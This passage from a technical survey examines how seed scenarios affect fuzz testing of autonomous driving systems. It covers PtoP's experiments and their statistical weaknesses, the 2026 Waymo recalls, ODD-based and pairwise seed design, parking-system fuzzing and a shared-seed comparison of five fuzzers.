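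The danger increases to the right for both particles, but the left one moves slightly left because the repulsion is stronger than the pull toward danger. With a step size of 0.05, the particles move to about 0.39 and 0.68, so the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.29. Without repulsion, both would move right at the same speed and the gap would stay the same.

After each step, PtoP separates actors that are less than a lane width apart and keeps all actors within the length and width of the map. These limits prevent overlapping cars, but they don't by themselves ensure that an actor is on a road.

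The particles are actors within one scene, so the repulsion spreads five actors around the ego vehicle. It does not directly make seeds differ from one another, which is left to adaptive random testing.

Varied starting seeds also help because particles tend to settle in the regions of high probability closest to where they start, as D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) found in *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent*. In a test with 16 such regions on a grid, the particles reached only the four nearest. D'Angelo and Fortuin solved this by weakening the attraction at first, so that the particles could spread out before they settled. PtoP relies on its varied starting seeds instead.

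### From the seed to the drive

The seed sets only how the drive starts. A separate component, the online tester, controls the actors during the drive and tries to cause a violation. PtoP can work with different testers, and Liang and colleagues used two.

One is an adaptation of *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022). *KING* simulates ordinary traffic and adjusts the other vehicles' steering and acceleration to bring one of them closer to the ego vehicle, repeating both steps until there is a collision. It uses a simple mathematical model of how vehicles move to calculate which adjustments will help. In PtoP's version, the hazard model guides the adjustments while the simulation is running.

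The other tester uses reinforcement learning, with each actor earning a higher reward the closer it gets to the ego vehicle. These actors were first trained for 1,000 drives on each map, which would take about 15 hours per map at 54 seconds a drive. Liang and colleagues' statement that PtoP needs no pre-training therefore applies only to the version with KING.

Both testers make the actors approach the ego vehicle, so fairness is a concern. PtoP counts any collision with another vehicle as a violation, whoever caused it. When Hanselmann and colleagues collected training data, they kept only scenarios in which a rule-based driver with exact knowledge of the traffic could find a safe way through. PtoP could apply the same check to its violations.

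Some of the cases that Liang and colleagues examined by hand illustrate the problem. In one, a cyclist suddenly merges in front of Apollo, which brakes sharply but still hits the cyclist. In another, Apollo crosses a solid line to avoid a car cutting in, which may well have been the safest choice. A third is more clearly Apollo's fault, because it stays behind two crashed cars although the lane to its right is free.

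### The experiments

Liang and colleagues used four CARLA maps: Town01 (a small town), Town04 (mainly motorway), Town07 (rural) and Town10 (a city). Every scenario had 20 actors, a mix of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each configuration ran 400 times, and they repeated the whole set four times. The oracles reported collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds although a feasible path existed. (The last limit is much stricter than DriveFuzz's 60 seconds.)

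The experiments covered Apollo 8.0, Autoware and CARLA's own traffic controller, Traffic Manager. Apollo had the fewest violations on every map, in 18% to 30% of runs depending on the map and the tester, compared with 21% to 38% for the other two. These results show that PtoP works with all three systems. The main baselines ran only on Apollo, so the results don't show that PtoP's seeds improve testing for all three.

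The three main baselines were:

- **MOSAT**, which uses a genetic algorithm and gives each actor a fixed list of ten manoeuvres.
- **GARL**, which combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning. Its developers originally designed it to test drone landings.
- **KING**, in the version described above, starting from random seeds.

The first two use NSGA-II as their genetic algorithm. One of its two scores rewards diversity. The other records only whether a violation occurred, so a near miss scores the same there as an uneventful drive. PtoP's hazard model, however, learns from near misses, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how it spreads its seeds.

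Liang and colleagues measured the variety of the violations in two main ways. **Parameter distance** is the average distance between the starting scenes of all pairs of violations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Each scene also forms a pair with itself, at distance zero. Two violations that are 0.6 apart therefore have a parameter distance of (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.3.

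**Map coverage** is the share of a map's spawn points at which an actor started within 50 metres of the ego vehicle in at least one scenario that ended in a violation.

| Map | Measure | PtoP | MOSAT | GARL | KING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | Violation rate | 23.06% | 19.38% | 18.06% | 21.00% |
| | Parameter distance | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.302 |
| | Map coverage | 31.17% | 25.96% | 25.22% | 25.25% |
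| Town04 | Violation rate | 18.31% | 15.69% | 15.00% | 15.19% |
| | Parameter distance | 0.317 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| | Map coverage | 20.53% | 15.31% | 15.78% | 15.23% |
| Town07 | Violation rate | 30.13% | 24.00% | 24.63% | 26.13% |
| | Parameter distance | 0.319 | 0.281 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| | Map coverage | 79.65% | 55.70% | 56.48% | 75.18% |
| Town10 | Violation rate | 19.81% | 17.38% | 17.89% | 17.13% |
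| | Parameter distance | 0.315 | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.292 |
| | Map coverage | 63.54% | 57.04% | 54.41% | 56.31% |

PtoP has the best result in every row. The paper's headline gains, however, are relative increases and not percentage points. The "27.68%" improvement in violation rate is the rise from GARL's 18.06% to PtoP's 23.06% in Town01, which is five percentage points. The "16.78%" for map coverage is a rise of about nine points over GARL in Town10, and the "9.6%" for diversity is the difference between 0.302 and 0.331. (The last two are not even the largest relative gains in the table. In Town07, PtoP's map coverage is 43% higher than MOSAT's.)

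KING is the most informative baseline because these PtoP results also use KING's tester, so the two methods differ only in their seeds. PtoP's violation rate is 2.1 to 4.0 percentage points higher, or 8 to 16 more violations in 400 runs. PtoP also finds its first ten violations sooner. In Town01 it takes 39.5 runs and KING takes 45, a difference of about five minutes at 54 seconds per run.

### How much the variety measures mean

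Part of the gain in parameter distance is expected, because PtoP chooses seeds that are far apart and its violations therefore start from scenes that are far apart. These violations may still share a cause, since one fault can appear at opposite ends of the map, as in scenoRITA's counts. Conversely, a small change in position can expose a different bug.

The distance may also depend on the order a seed lists its actors in. If two identical cars swap places in the list, the scene is the same, but a simple comparison of coordinates would treat it as new.

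Map coverage has a different weakness because it tends to rise with the number of violations. In Town04, PtoP had about 73 violations per 400 runs and KING about 61, so PtoP's violations would probably involve more spawn points even if both drew their scenes in the same way.

Liang and colleagues also measured the share of each map's waypoints that the actors passed during the drives. KING with random seeds covered slightly more than PtoP on all four maps, by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points, so spreading out the starting points did not make the actors drive over more of the road network.

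*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises test methods for relying on isolated measures of diversity that ignore how factors interact. A better test of PtoP would group the violations by cause and count the groups for each method.

### Removing parts of the seeder

Liang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of PtoP. In one, random seeds replaced the adaptive random ones, but SVGD still adjusted them. In the other, a genetic algorithm replaced the whole seeder. KING with random seeds provides a third comparison. The table gives averages over the four maps, all with Apollo:

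| How the seeds arise | Violation rate | Parameter distance | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9% | 0.294 | 43.0% |
| Random, then SVGD | 19.7% | 0.296 | 46.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.2% | 0.292 | 39.2% |
| Adaptive random, then SVGD (PtoP) | 22.8% | 0.321 | 48.7% |

Replacing adaptive seeds with random ones lowered the violation rate by roughly three points on each map and reduced parameter distance to about the level of the baselines. Map coverage fell mainly in Town07 and was slightly higher with random seeds in Town04 and Town10.

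The genetic algorithm did no better than random seeds on parameter distance and worse on map coverage, mainly because of Town07. Its violation rate was about the same. This agrees with what Sorokin and colleagues found for valet parking, although PtoP's genetic algorithm might have done better with a score that rewarded near misses.

The comparison between the first two rows is more surprising. SVGD is supposed to move actors to more dangerous positions, but when it started from random seeds, it raised map coverage by a few points and did not increase the violation rate.

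Liang and colleagues explain the results by saying that adaptive random testing finds new kinds of failure and SVGD explores each of them. This would fit with D'Angelo and Fortuin's finding that the particles' starting points matter. Varied seeds might also provide better training data for the hazard model. A simpler possibility is that the adaptive seeds account for nearly all of the results and SVGD adds little. Testing this would require running adaptive seeds without SVGD, which Liang and colleagues' experiments don't include.

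In Liang and colleagues' results, diversity also seems to depend on SVGD's settings, although they say that PtoP is not very sensitive to these settings within reasonable ranges. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 gave a parameter distance of 0.29, about the same as the baselines. Raising it to 5 made the actors crowd together unrealistically. Using 20 particles instead of five in Town04 reduced the distance to 0.25, well below that of random seeds there.

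### Which differences are statistically clear

Liang and colleagues compared PtoP with each baseline using paired t-tests on the four repetitions. The difference in parameter distance was significant on every map and against every baseline. The results for violation rates were less consistent:

| Baseline | Town01 | Town04 | Town07 | Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAT | p = 0.022 | p = 0.036 | p = 0.018 | p = 0.175 |
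| GARL | p = 0.005 | p = 0.012 | p = 0.030 | p = 0.321 |
| KING | p = 0.279 | p = 0.004 | p = 0.101 | p = 0.035 |

PtoP has no clear advantage over MOSAT or GARL in Town10, or over KING in Town01 or Town07, at the usual 0.05 threshold. The result against KING in Town10 is also doubtful, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero, which should not happen when p is below 0.05 in a test of this kind.

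Town01 has a bigger problem, because two of its results can't both describe the same four repetitions. The table of results shows PtoP ahead of KING by 2.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +0.9 points, so its midpoint is negative and favours KING.

The figures for map coverage also disagree. In Town07, PtoP's lead over MOSAT is 24 points in the results, but the confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 9.6. Perhaps the results combine the violations of all four repetitions while the tests treat each repetition separately. PtoP leads in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

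Liang and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal distribution. They report p = 0.125 in several cases and attribute this to the small sample. With four pairs, 0.125 is the lowest p-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give, so the test could not have shown a significant difference. They did not report significance tests for the reduced versions of PtoP in the comparison above. The main evidence for adaptive seeding is therefore that it raised the violation rate on all four maps.

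### The comparison with TARGET

TARGET generates tests from traffic rules instead of searching for dangerous starting positions. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, PtoP found an average of 91.31 violations in six hours, and TARGET found 40.5.

They say they counted only collisions, lane departures and immobility, which both tools can detect, and used both Apollo and Autoware. But PtoP's figure, 91.31, is exactly its average number of violations per 400 runs with Apollo alone, calculated from the main experiment's violation rates, which also include red-light violations. The figure may therefore cover one driving system and four types of violation, which would make the comparison less equal than it seems.

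The result is also weak evidence about seed quality, because the two tools generate and control traffic in different ways. A tool designed to test particular traffic rules may find fewer violations but cover more rules. The count also doesn't exclude repeated violations with the same cause.

### Whether the scenarios look realistic

Liang and colleagues showed 12 randomly selected videos to 30 experienced drivers recruited online. The drivers rated how realistic the surrounding vehicles' movements were, on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". Every video had a median rating of at least neutral, and only one had an average below neutral. Agreement between the drivers was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.714, where 1 is perfect agreement.

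One driver did not believe that two cars would collide by changing lanes at the same moment, and another complained that the vehicles "were constantly changing lanes". Both problems come mainly from the online tester, so the study provides only weak evidence about the seeds, especially since the drivers did not rate comparison videos made with random seeds or recorded from real traffic. The drivers were also not asked whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the violation.

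### Actors at rest and unchanged weather

All of PtoP's actors start at rest, like AV-Fuzzer's. This avoids unfair starts but makes the first seconds unrealistic, particularly on a motorway, where stationary vehicles are rare. A seed can't begin with a cyclist already crossing the road or a lorry overtaking at 90 km/h. The online tester has to create such situations during the drive and may not have enough time or space. Starting speeds would be easy to add to the seed, but the hazard model would need them as inputs, and the seeder would have to check stopping distances.

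The seed doesn't include weather, light or road grip either, so PtoP can search thousands of traffic arrangements without trying any in fog or at night. Two runs with the same positions also count as the same seed, even if one is in sunshine and the other on a flooded road. A tester could repeat the search in each kind of weather, which takes six hours each time. Adding weather to the seed would take less time, but someone would have to decide how much a change from sun to heavy rain should count compared with a change such as moving a car by ten metres.

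## The 2026 Waymo recalls: which roads, weather and traffic seeds should cover

PtoP's seeds don't include weather, and every other tool covered so far omits something that robotaxis encounter on real roads. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued US recalls over four such conditions: flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Published seeds rarely contain any of these, and the usual mutations can't add most of them.

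### The four recalls

Waymo owns all the affected cars, so in these recalls it changes the software or restricts where the cars drive. It reports each recall to the road safety agency NHTSA. The first two rows of the table are based on the agency's letters *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (NHTSA, 2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026). The November rows are based on the press reports *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

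| Condition | Reported | Vehicles | Stated defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 1 May | 3,791 | On faster roads, the car may slow down and then drive into standing water |
| Freeway construction zones | 12 June | 3,871 | The car may enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November | 4,488 | The car may enter a closed lane and continue in it |
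| Police hand signals | 19 November | 4,488 | The car may not stay stopped after an officer has signalled it to stop |

The vehicle numbers shouldn't be added up, because they largely describe the same growing fleet.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report.

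DriveFuzz's puddles only reduce grip, so they test whether the ADS can control the car once it is on them. The standing-water setting in CARLA's weather makes the road look wet, but the water has no depth. Neither can substitute for a flood, because neither forces the ADS to decide whether to stop, which is the decision the Waymo car got wrong.

A tester could approximate a flood by drawing a sheet of water across the road and treating the area as forbidden. The test is fair only if the ego vehicle can detect the water in time to stop. From 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with the half-second delay and 8 m/s² of braking used earlier, it needs about 29 metres to stop. If rain halves the braking, it needs about 49 metres.

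### Construction zones and closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents that the construction-zone recall followed. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the incidents to the ADS giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

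Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new version. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. But Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. By late November, Waymo still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

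Most of the fuzzers described so far can't produce a closed lane. Their maps have fixed lanes, and they add vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians or puddles, but not cones. CARLA provides cones, barriers and warning signs that a script can place, so a tester can build the seed by hand. The map will still list the lane as open, which is useful because the ADS has to detect the cones.

A seed based on the Bay Area incidents needs a row of cones and a hazard in the open lane, such as a slow lorry, that gives the car a reason to enter the closed lane. Useful mutations would move the lorry, remove a cone or change the spacing between cones. On a 65 mph road, US guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart, so a car can easily fit between them.

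### Police officers and hand signals

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. The recall covers software that predates a 17 September update, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the regulator's notice. Waymo completed the fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

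The seeds described so far give a pedestrian a position, a speed and perhaps a path, but no gestures. CARLA lets a script pose a pedestrian's limbs, so a tester could make a pedestrian play an officer signalling "stop". A passing van could then recreate the obstruction by blocking the ego vehicle's view for three seconds while the officer keeps signalling, and a fuzzer could vary that duration. SLaFE, which builds seeds from traffic laws, might generate such a scene from a law on obeying officers, but it would need hand signals in its fixed list of states.

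A moving police car can also close a road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. In November, a Waymo car tried to overtake a patrol car doing this and briefly drove onto the shoulder. DriveFuzz could reproduce the weaving with timed lane changes, but it describes no mutation for the flashing lights, which mean drivers must stay behind.

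School buses pose a similar problem. In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the reported violations happened after the update. A seed for this would need a school bus whose lights determine whether nearby cars may pass it.

### What the usual oracles miss

A suitable seed reveals a failure only if the oracle can detect it. A car that drives between two cones and continues along a closed lane at the speed limit may not hit anything, leave its lane or run a red light, so none of the five usual oracles would report a violation. They would also miss a car that drives slowly into deep water, unless it gets stuck.

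The immobility oracle may even report a violation when the car correctly obeys a police officer. PtoP allows a car to stand still for at most 15 seconds if a feasible path exists, but an officer may stop traffic for a minute while the road ahead is clear. Each new condition therefore needs its own rule, such as "do not enter this area" or "do not move until the officer signals".

### From an ODD to a list of conditions

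Recalls reveal gaps only after something has gone wrong on the road. A more systematic way to choose seeds is to start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, divides these conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements (mainly the traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

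PAS 1883, an earlier British specification with a similar structure, shows how detailed such a list can be. It has separate entries for wet roads, standing water and flooded roadways, and it includes roadworks among temporary structures. It also classifies rain as light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 mm and heavy up to 50 mm.

To turn such a description into seeds, a tester can proceed as follows:

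1. Mark each entry as permitted, excluded or permitted only under some condition.
2. Divide measured quantities into ranges, as with the rain.
3. Write at least one seed for each permitted entry and range.
4. Add seeds just outside the limits, to check that the ADS notices and responds safely.
5. List the entries that the simulator can't reproduce, and test those some other way.

Step 4 matters for floods because a road can flood after a car has set off, even though Waymo's interim measure narrowed the conditions in which its cars operate. Testers therefore need a flood seed even if the ODD excludes floods. The list may also miss cases such as an officer directing traffic. The officer would probably count as a pedestrian, so a tester who covered "pedestrians" only with someone crossing the road would never test a hand signal.

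Two other standards concern what to do with the scenarios. ISO 34502 bases safety evaluation on scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Preventable means, roughly, that a competent and careful driver should be able to avoid the crash, which is close to validity in the sense of a fair test. The standard also groups risks by whether they affect perception, judgement or control. Existing seeds with water miss the April failure because CARLA's wet road tests perception and DriveFuzz's puddle tests control, while the Waymo car made an error of judgement.

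The safety standard ISO 21448, whose labels Dai and colleagues used to measure the diversity of SCTrans, divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers should make known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones. A seed based on a recall tests for a known hazard, and mutating it may reveal an unknown one. Simulation can do only part of this work, since more than half of the standard's labels can't appear in a simulated scenario.

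### Sampling by frequency or by risk

After listing the conditions, the tester has to decide how many seeds each one gets. One option is to match their frequency on real roads. Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes a flooded lane. In 400 runs sampled by frequency, the chance of getting at least one flooded lane is about 4%.

The alternative is to sample by risk, which gives more runs to conditions where failures are likely or severe. Suppose the tester runs 200 ordinary drives and 200 floods:

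| | Share of real drives | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 99.99% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Flood | 0.01% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The test finds a serious weakness, but its overall failure rate of 25.5% says nothing about ordinary service. To estimate that, the tester has to weight each rate by its share of real drives:

$$0.9999 \times 1\% + 0.0001 \times 50\% \approx 1.005\%$$

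Sampling by risk is better for a seed corpus because the purpose of fuzzing is to find failures. Fuzzing results can't provide a realistic failure rate, since mutation and selection push scenarios towards danger. For example, PtoP's 23% violation rate in Town01 doesn't estimate how often Apollo would fail on a real street.

Nobody knows the risk of a condition before testing it, so a sensible compromise is to give every condition in the ODD a minimum number of seeds, then add more where failures or recalls suggest a problem.

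### Covering the combinations

Some failures need two conditions at once, as when the Bay Area cars met both a closed lane and another hazard. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five road types, 4 kinds of weather, 3 light levels and 4 traffic levels give 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. Running each once takes ten hours at DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds per run.

A cheaper goal is to cover every pair of values, such as fog with heavy traffic, at least once. This takes at least 20 seeds, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of road type and weather and each seed can contain only one of them. Twenty are also enough here. Each cell in this table is one seed, with its traffic and light:

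| Road | Clear | Cloudy | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban street | None, day | Light, dusk | Medium, night | Heavy, day |
| Highway | Light, night | None, day | Heavy, day | Medium, dusk |
| Interchange | Medium, day | Heavy, night | None, dusk | Light, day |
| Intersection | Heavy, dusk | Medium, day | Light, day | None, night |
| Roundabout | Light, day | None, dusk | Heavy, night | Medium, day |

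These 20 seeds would take 50 minutes to run and cover all 95 pairs of values. DriveFuzz's 40 seeds, all set on empty roads in clear daylight, cover only 5 of the 240 combinations and 18 of the 95 pairs. Mutation can reach the others, but it reaches heavy traffic only late in the search, if at all.

Covering every pair doesn't cover every combination of three. For instance, no seed in the table has fog, night and heavy traffic together. Covering all combinations of three would take at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 seeds.

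The table also has no floods or closures, because they weren't listed as values. A fifth factor could have the values "normal", "flood", "roadworks", "closed lane" and "officer directing traffic". This would raise the number of combinations from 240 to 1,200, but the minimum needed to cover every pair of values would rise only from 20 to 25. Some pairs make no sense, such as an officer directing traffic at an intersection on an open stretch of highway, so the tester has to exclude those first.

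Even with full coverage, one seed for "intersection, rain, light traffic, day" includes few of the positions the other cars could be in, so the fuzzer still has to mutate it.

### Evidence on weather and light

The share of the corpus that should cover weather and light depends on how often they cause failures, and the evidence on that is poor. Weather seemed to have little effect on the bugs DriveFuzz found, whereas ScenarioFuzz revealed that one system perceived much less at night. The two fuzzers tested different systems, so both findings may be right.

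Real collisions don't settle the question either, because California's collision reports don't include mileage. In the sample that Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi analysed, 5% of the collisions happened in rain. The collision rate in rain was about half the dry-weather rate if the cars drove 10% of their miles in rain, but about 2.6 times the dry-weather rate if they drove only 2% in rain. The figures for darkness have the same problem.

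A controlled test would run the same seeds twice, changing only the light or the weather. Suppose a tester runs 200 seeds by day and again by night, and 20 have different outcomes. If 15 fail only at night and 5 only by day, a sign test gives p = 0.04, which is moderate evidence that darkness matters. The tester should also repeat the daytime runs, because some outcomes change by chance, as *DeFT* found with Apollo.

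The simulator limits how realistic such a test can be. According to CARLA's documentation, changes in the weather affect its camera images but not the physics. Heavy rain therefore doesn't lengthen the stopping distance unless the tester also lowers the road's grip, and it doesn't automatically disturb the lidar. CARLA has a separate setting that weakens lidar returns with distance, but this doesn't recreate the false echoes that real raindrops can cause.

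CARLA simulates night driving more credibly than rain. Darkness mainly affects cameras, because lidar supplies its own light, and CARLA can render camera images with a movable sun, street lights and headlights. Those images still differ from a real camera's. Apollo's built-in simulation, which scenoRITA uses, tests only planning, so it can't show how weather or light affects perception.

A tester can also remove this effect by accident if the simulator gives the ADS the exact position of every object, because fog and darkness then hide nothing. The seed corpus may list many kinds of weather that make no difference to what the system perceives.

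### Parking

A parking system needs different seeds, mutations and oracles from one that drives on public roads. *APSFuzz* (Bu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer for parking systems and tests Autoware's parking functions in CARLA on six maps, two each with parallel, perpendicular and angled spaces.

The seeds are as simple as DriveFuzz's. Bu and colleagues built several by hand for each map, and each contains only the ego vehicle's start and goal. Mutation then adds barriers, pedestrians who stand still or walk in a straight line, and cars that stand still or pull into or out of a space.

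On a road, a fuzzer can use the lanes to predict where the ego vehicle will go. In a car park, the ADS can choose among many paths, so APSFuzz uses the path from the previous run as a guide:

1. It draws random settings for a new car and plans the car's route.
2. If the route doesn't meet the ego vehicle's previous path, it tries again, up to ten times. For a pedestrian or barrier, it picks a point on that path and builds the rest around it.
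3. During the run, it adjusts the other car's speed so that both vehicles reach the meeting point at about the same time. The other car stops if something blocks its way.

The third step avoids some of the unfair crashes that fixed trajectories cause, but APSFuzz does not describe any check of whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision.

The oracles also differ from those for public roads. Lane departures and red lights matter little in a car park, but the final position of the car does:

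| Oracle | Reports a violation when | Distinct failing scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The ego vehicle hits something | 8 |
| Stuck | The ADS makes no driving decision for 50 seconds | 32 |
| Timeout | Parking takes more than 120 seconds | 19 |
| Pose error | The parked car is more than 15 degrees out of line | 15 |

Only 8 of the 74 failing scenarios were collisions, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed most of them.

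Bu and colleagues traced the 74 scenarios to five causes. The scenarios far outnumber the causes partly because APSFuzz classifies a stuck car by the number, type and position of the objects around it, so one fault can appear as many distinct scenarios. Autoware's developers confirmed three of the five causes and had fixed one by publication.

In the fixed bug, Autoware planned its path too close to other cars. When a nearby car crept towards the path at 0.02 m/s, or 2.4 metres in two minutes, each movement made Autoware stop and plan again until the two minutes ran out. Few drivers would move this slowly, and a minimum speed meant to keep traffic realistic would have hidden the bug.

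Bu and colleagues also removed parts of APSFuzz one at a time, with the same seeds and 80 runs per seed:

| Version | Distinct failing scenarios |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74 |
| Without planned encounters | 11 |
| Without speed adjustment during the run | 43 |
| With random choice of the next scenario to mutate | 40 |

The 85%, 41% and 45% reported as gains are roughly the shares of failing scenarios lost when each part is removed. The complete version found almost seven times as many failing scenarios as the one without planned encounters. Because the seeds contain so little, the results depend almost entirely on how the fuzzer adds traffic.

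Other gaps can't be filled by mutation. The maps have no ramps or irregular layouts, so APSFuzz can't test a spiral ramp in a multi-storey car park. In the experiments, Autoware also received the exact positions of the ego vehicle and all obstacles, because its perception and localisation worked poorly with CARLA. So adding a dark garage or a wet floor to the seeds would not have tested whether Autoware could detect a pedestrian in those conditions.

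## A comparison of fuzzers given the same seeds

Most published comparisons of fuzzers give a tester little help in choosing one, because each fuzzer started from its own seeds. In 2026, Yang and colleagues gave five fuzzers the same starting scenarios and oracles and ran them for about 500 hours in total. Changing the map changed which fuzzer came first. Swapping one set of seeds for a similar set on the same map also changed some rankings, but most of those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

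### Seeds as a confounder

Suppose fuzzer A starts at busy junctions and finds 60 failures in ten hours, while fuzzer B starts on quiet streets and finds 40. A looks better. Now suppose someone runs both fuzzers on both sets of seeds:

| | Busy junctions | Quiet streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer A | 60 | 30 |
| Fuzzer B | 70 | 40 |

When both fuzzers start from the same set of seeds, B finds ten more failures than A on either set, so the ranking reverses. The first comparison wrongly favored A because starting at junctions adds 30 failures, while B's better search adds only 10. The seeds were a confounder, meaning that they changed along with the fuzzer and also affected the result.

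Comparing fuzzers tested on different maps can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues tested the driving system InterFuser in the CARLA map Town01, DriveFuzz found an average of 63 unique violations and AV-Fuzzer found 34. In Town05, AV-Fuzzer found 63, so the two fuzzers would look equal if this result were compared with DriveFuzz's in Town01.

Seeds can also affect a fuzzer's feedback. *BehAVExplor* keeps scenarios in which the ego vehicle behaves in a new way, and it builds its first categories of behaviour by running its seeds. A different set of seeds therefore changes what counts as new, at least early in the search.

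One way to separate the effect of the seeds from that of the fuzzer is to keep the fuzzer fixed and change only the seeds, as Liang and colleagues did when they replaced PtoP's adaptive seeds with random ones. Another is to keep the seeds fixed and change the fuzzer. Yang and colleagues did both by running every fuzzer on several shared seed sets.

### Five fuzzers, three systems and four sets of seeds

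Four of the five fuzzers are familiar: DriveFuzz, ScenarioFuzz, SAMOTA and a version of AV-Fuzzer rewritten for CARLA. The fifth, TM-Fuzzer, manages traffic during the drive, adding vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and removing vehicles behind it.

The systems under test were Autoware and two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and LMDrive. LMDrive contains a large language model and takes its driving instructions in words.

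Yang and colleagues built two sets of 100 seeds for Town01 and two for Town05. For each seed, a program did the following:

1. It drew a random start and goal for the ego vehicle.
2. It added another vehicle, which started near the ego vehicle, had a route that crossed the ego vehicle's, or started anywhere on the map.
3. It added pedestrians and puddles and drew the weather at random.

The two sets for each map were generated in the same way from different random numbers, and they are fairly similar. In Town01, the average route was 515 metres in the first set and 540 metres in the second, and 49 and 54 of the other vehicles, respectively, started within 40 metres of the ego vehicle.

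The six shared oracles detected collisions, speeding, leaving the lane, running a red light, getting stuck and failing to reach the goal. Sharing them removed another source of unfairness, because the fuzzers' published code has different default times before a stationary car counts as stuck: 20 seconds in DriveFuzz, 30 in ScenarioFuzz and 60 in TM-Fuzzer. Yang and colleagues used 60 seconds for all the fuzzers. They treated two violations of the same type as duplicates if they happened less than 30 metres and 10 seconds apart.

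Each fuzzer ran for ten hours on each set of seeds. Because of compatibility problems, Autoware was tested only in Town01 and without the red-light oracle. At ten hours each, the 50 combinations of fuzzer, system and seed set account for all 500 hours, so each ran only once.

### How the rankings changed

The table gives the number of unique violations, with the highest in each row in bold.

| System | Seeds | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
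|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Town01, set 1 | 36 | 69 | 26 | 54 | **84** |
| | Town01, set 2 | 32 | 57 | 28 | 54 | **78** |
| | Town05, set 1 | 62 | 62 | 25 | **113** | 70 |
| | Town05, set 2 | 64 | 64 | 28 | **119** | 61 |
| LMDrive | Town01, set 1 | 54 | 48 | 46 | 40 | **59** |
| | Town01, set 2 | 50 | 57 | 32 | 52 | **63** |
| | Town05, set 1 | 44 | 56 | 10 | **67** | 61 |
| | Town05, set 2 | 49 | 59 | 50 | 57 | **68** |
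| Autoware | Town01, set 1 | 18 | 20 | 20 | **36** | 35 |
| | Town01, set 2 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 30 | **37** |

The map had a large effect on some fuzzers. On InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer's average rose from 54 in Town01 to 116 in Town05, while ScenarioFuzz's fell from 81 to 65.5. DriveFuzz averaged 63 on both maps. TM-Fuzzer's results were similar for both sets on each map, so its difference between maps is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues think TM-Fuzzer benefits from Town05's multi-lane roads, where the vehicles it adds can change lanes and overtake.

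TM-Fuzzer's developers reported that it outperforms DriveFuzz. The Town05 results on InterFuser support this, but DriveFuzz found more violations in Town01. A comparison on only one of these maps could therefore have favored either fuzzer, depending on the map.

In two cases, the best fuzzer also differed between two seed sets on the same map. With LMDrive in Town05, TM-Fuzzer led ScenarioFuzz 67 to 61 on the first set and trailed 57 to 68 on the second. With Autoware, it led 36 to 35 and then trailed 30 to 37.

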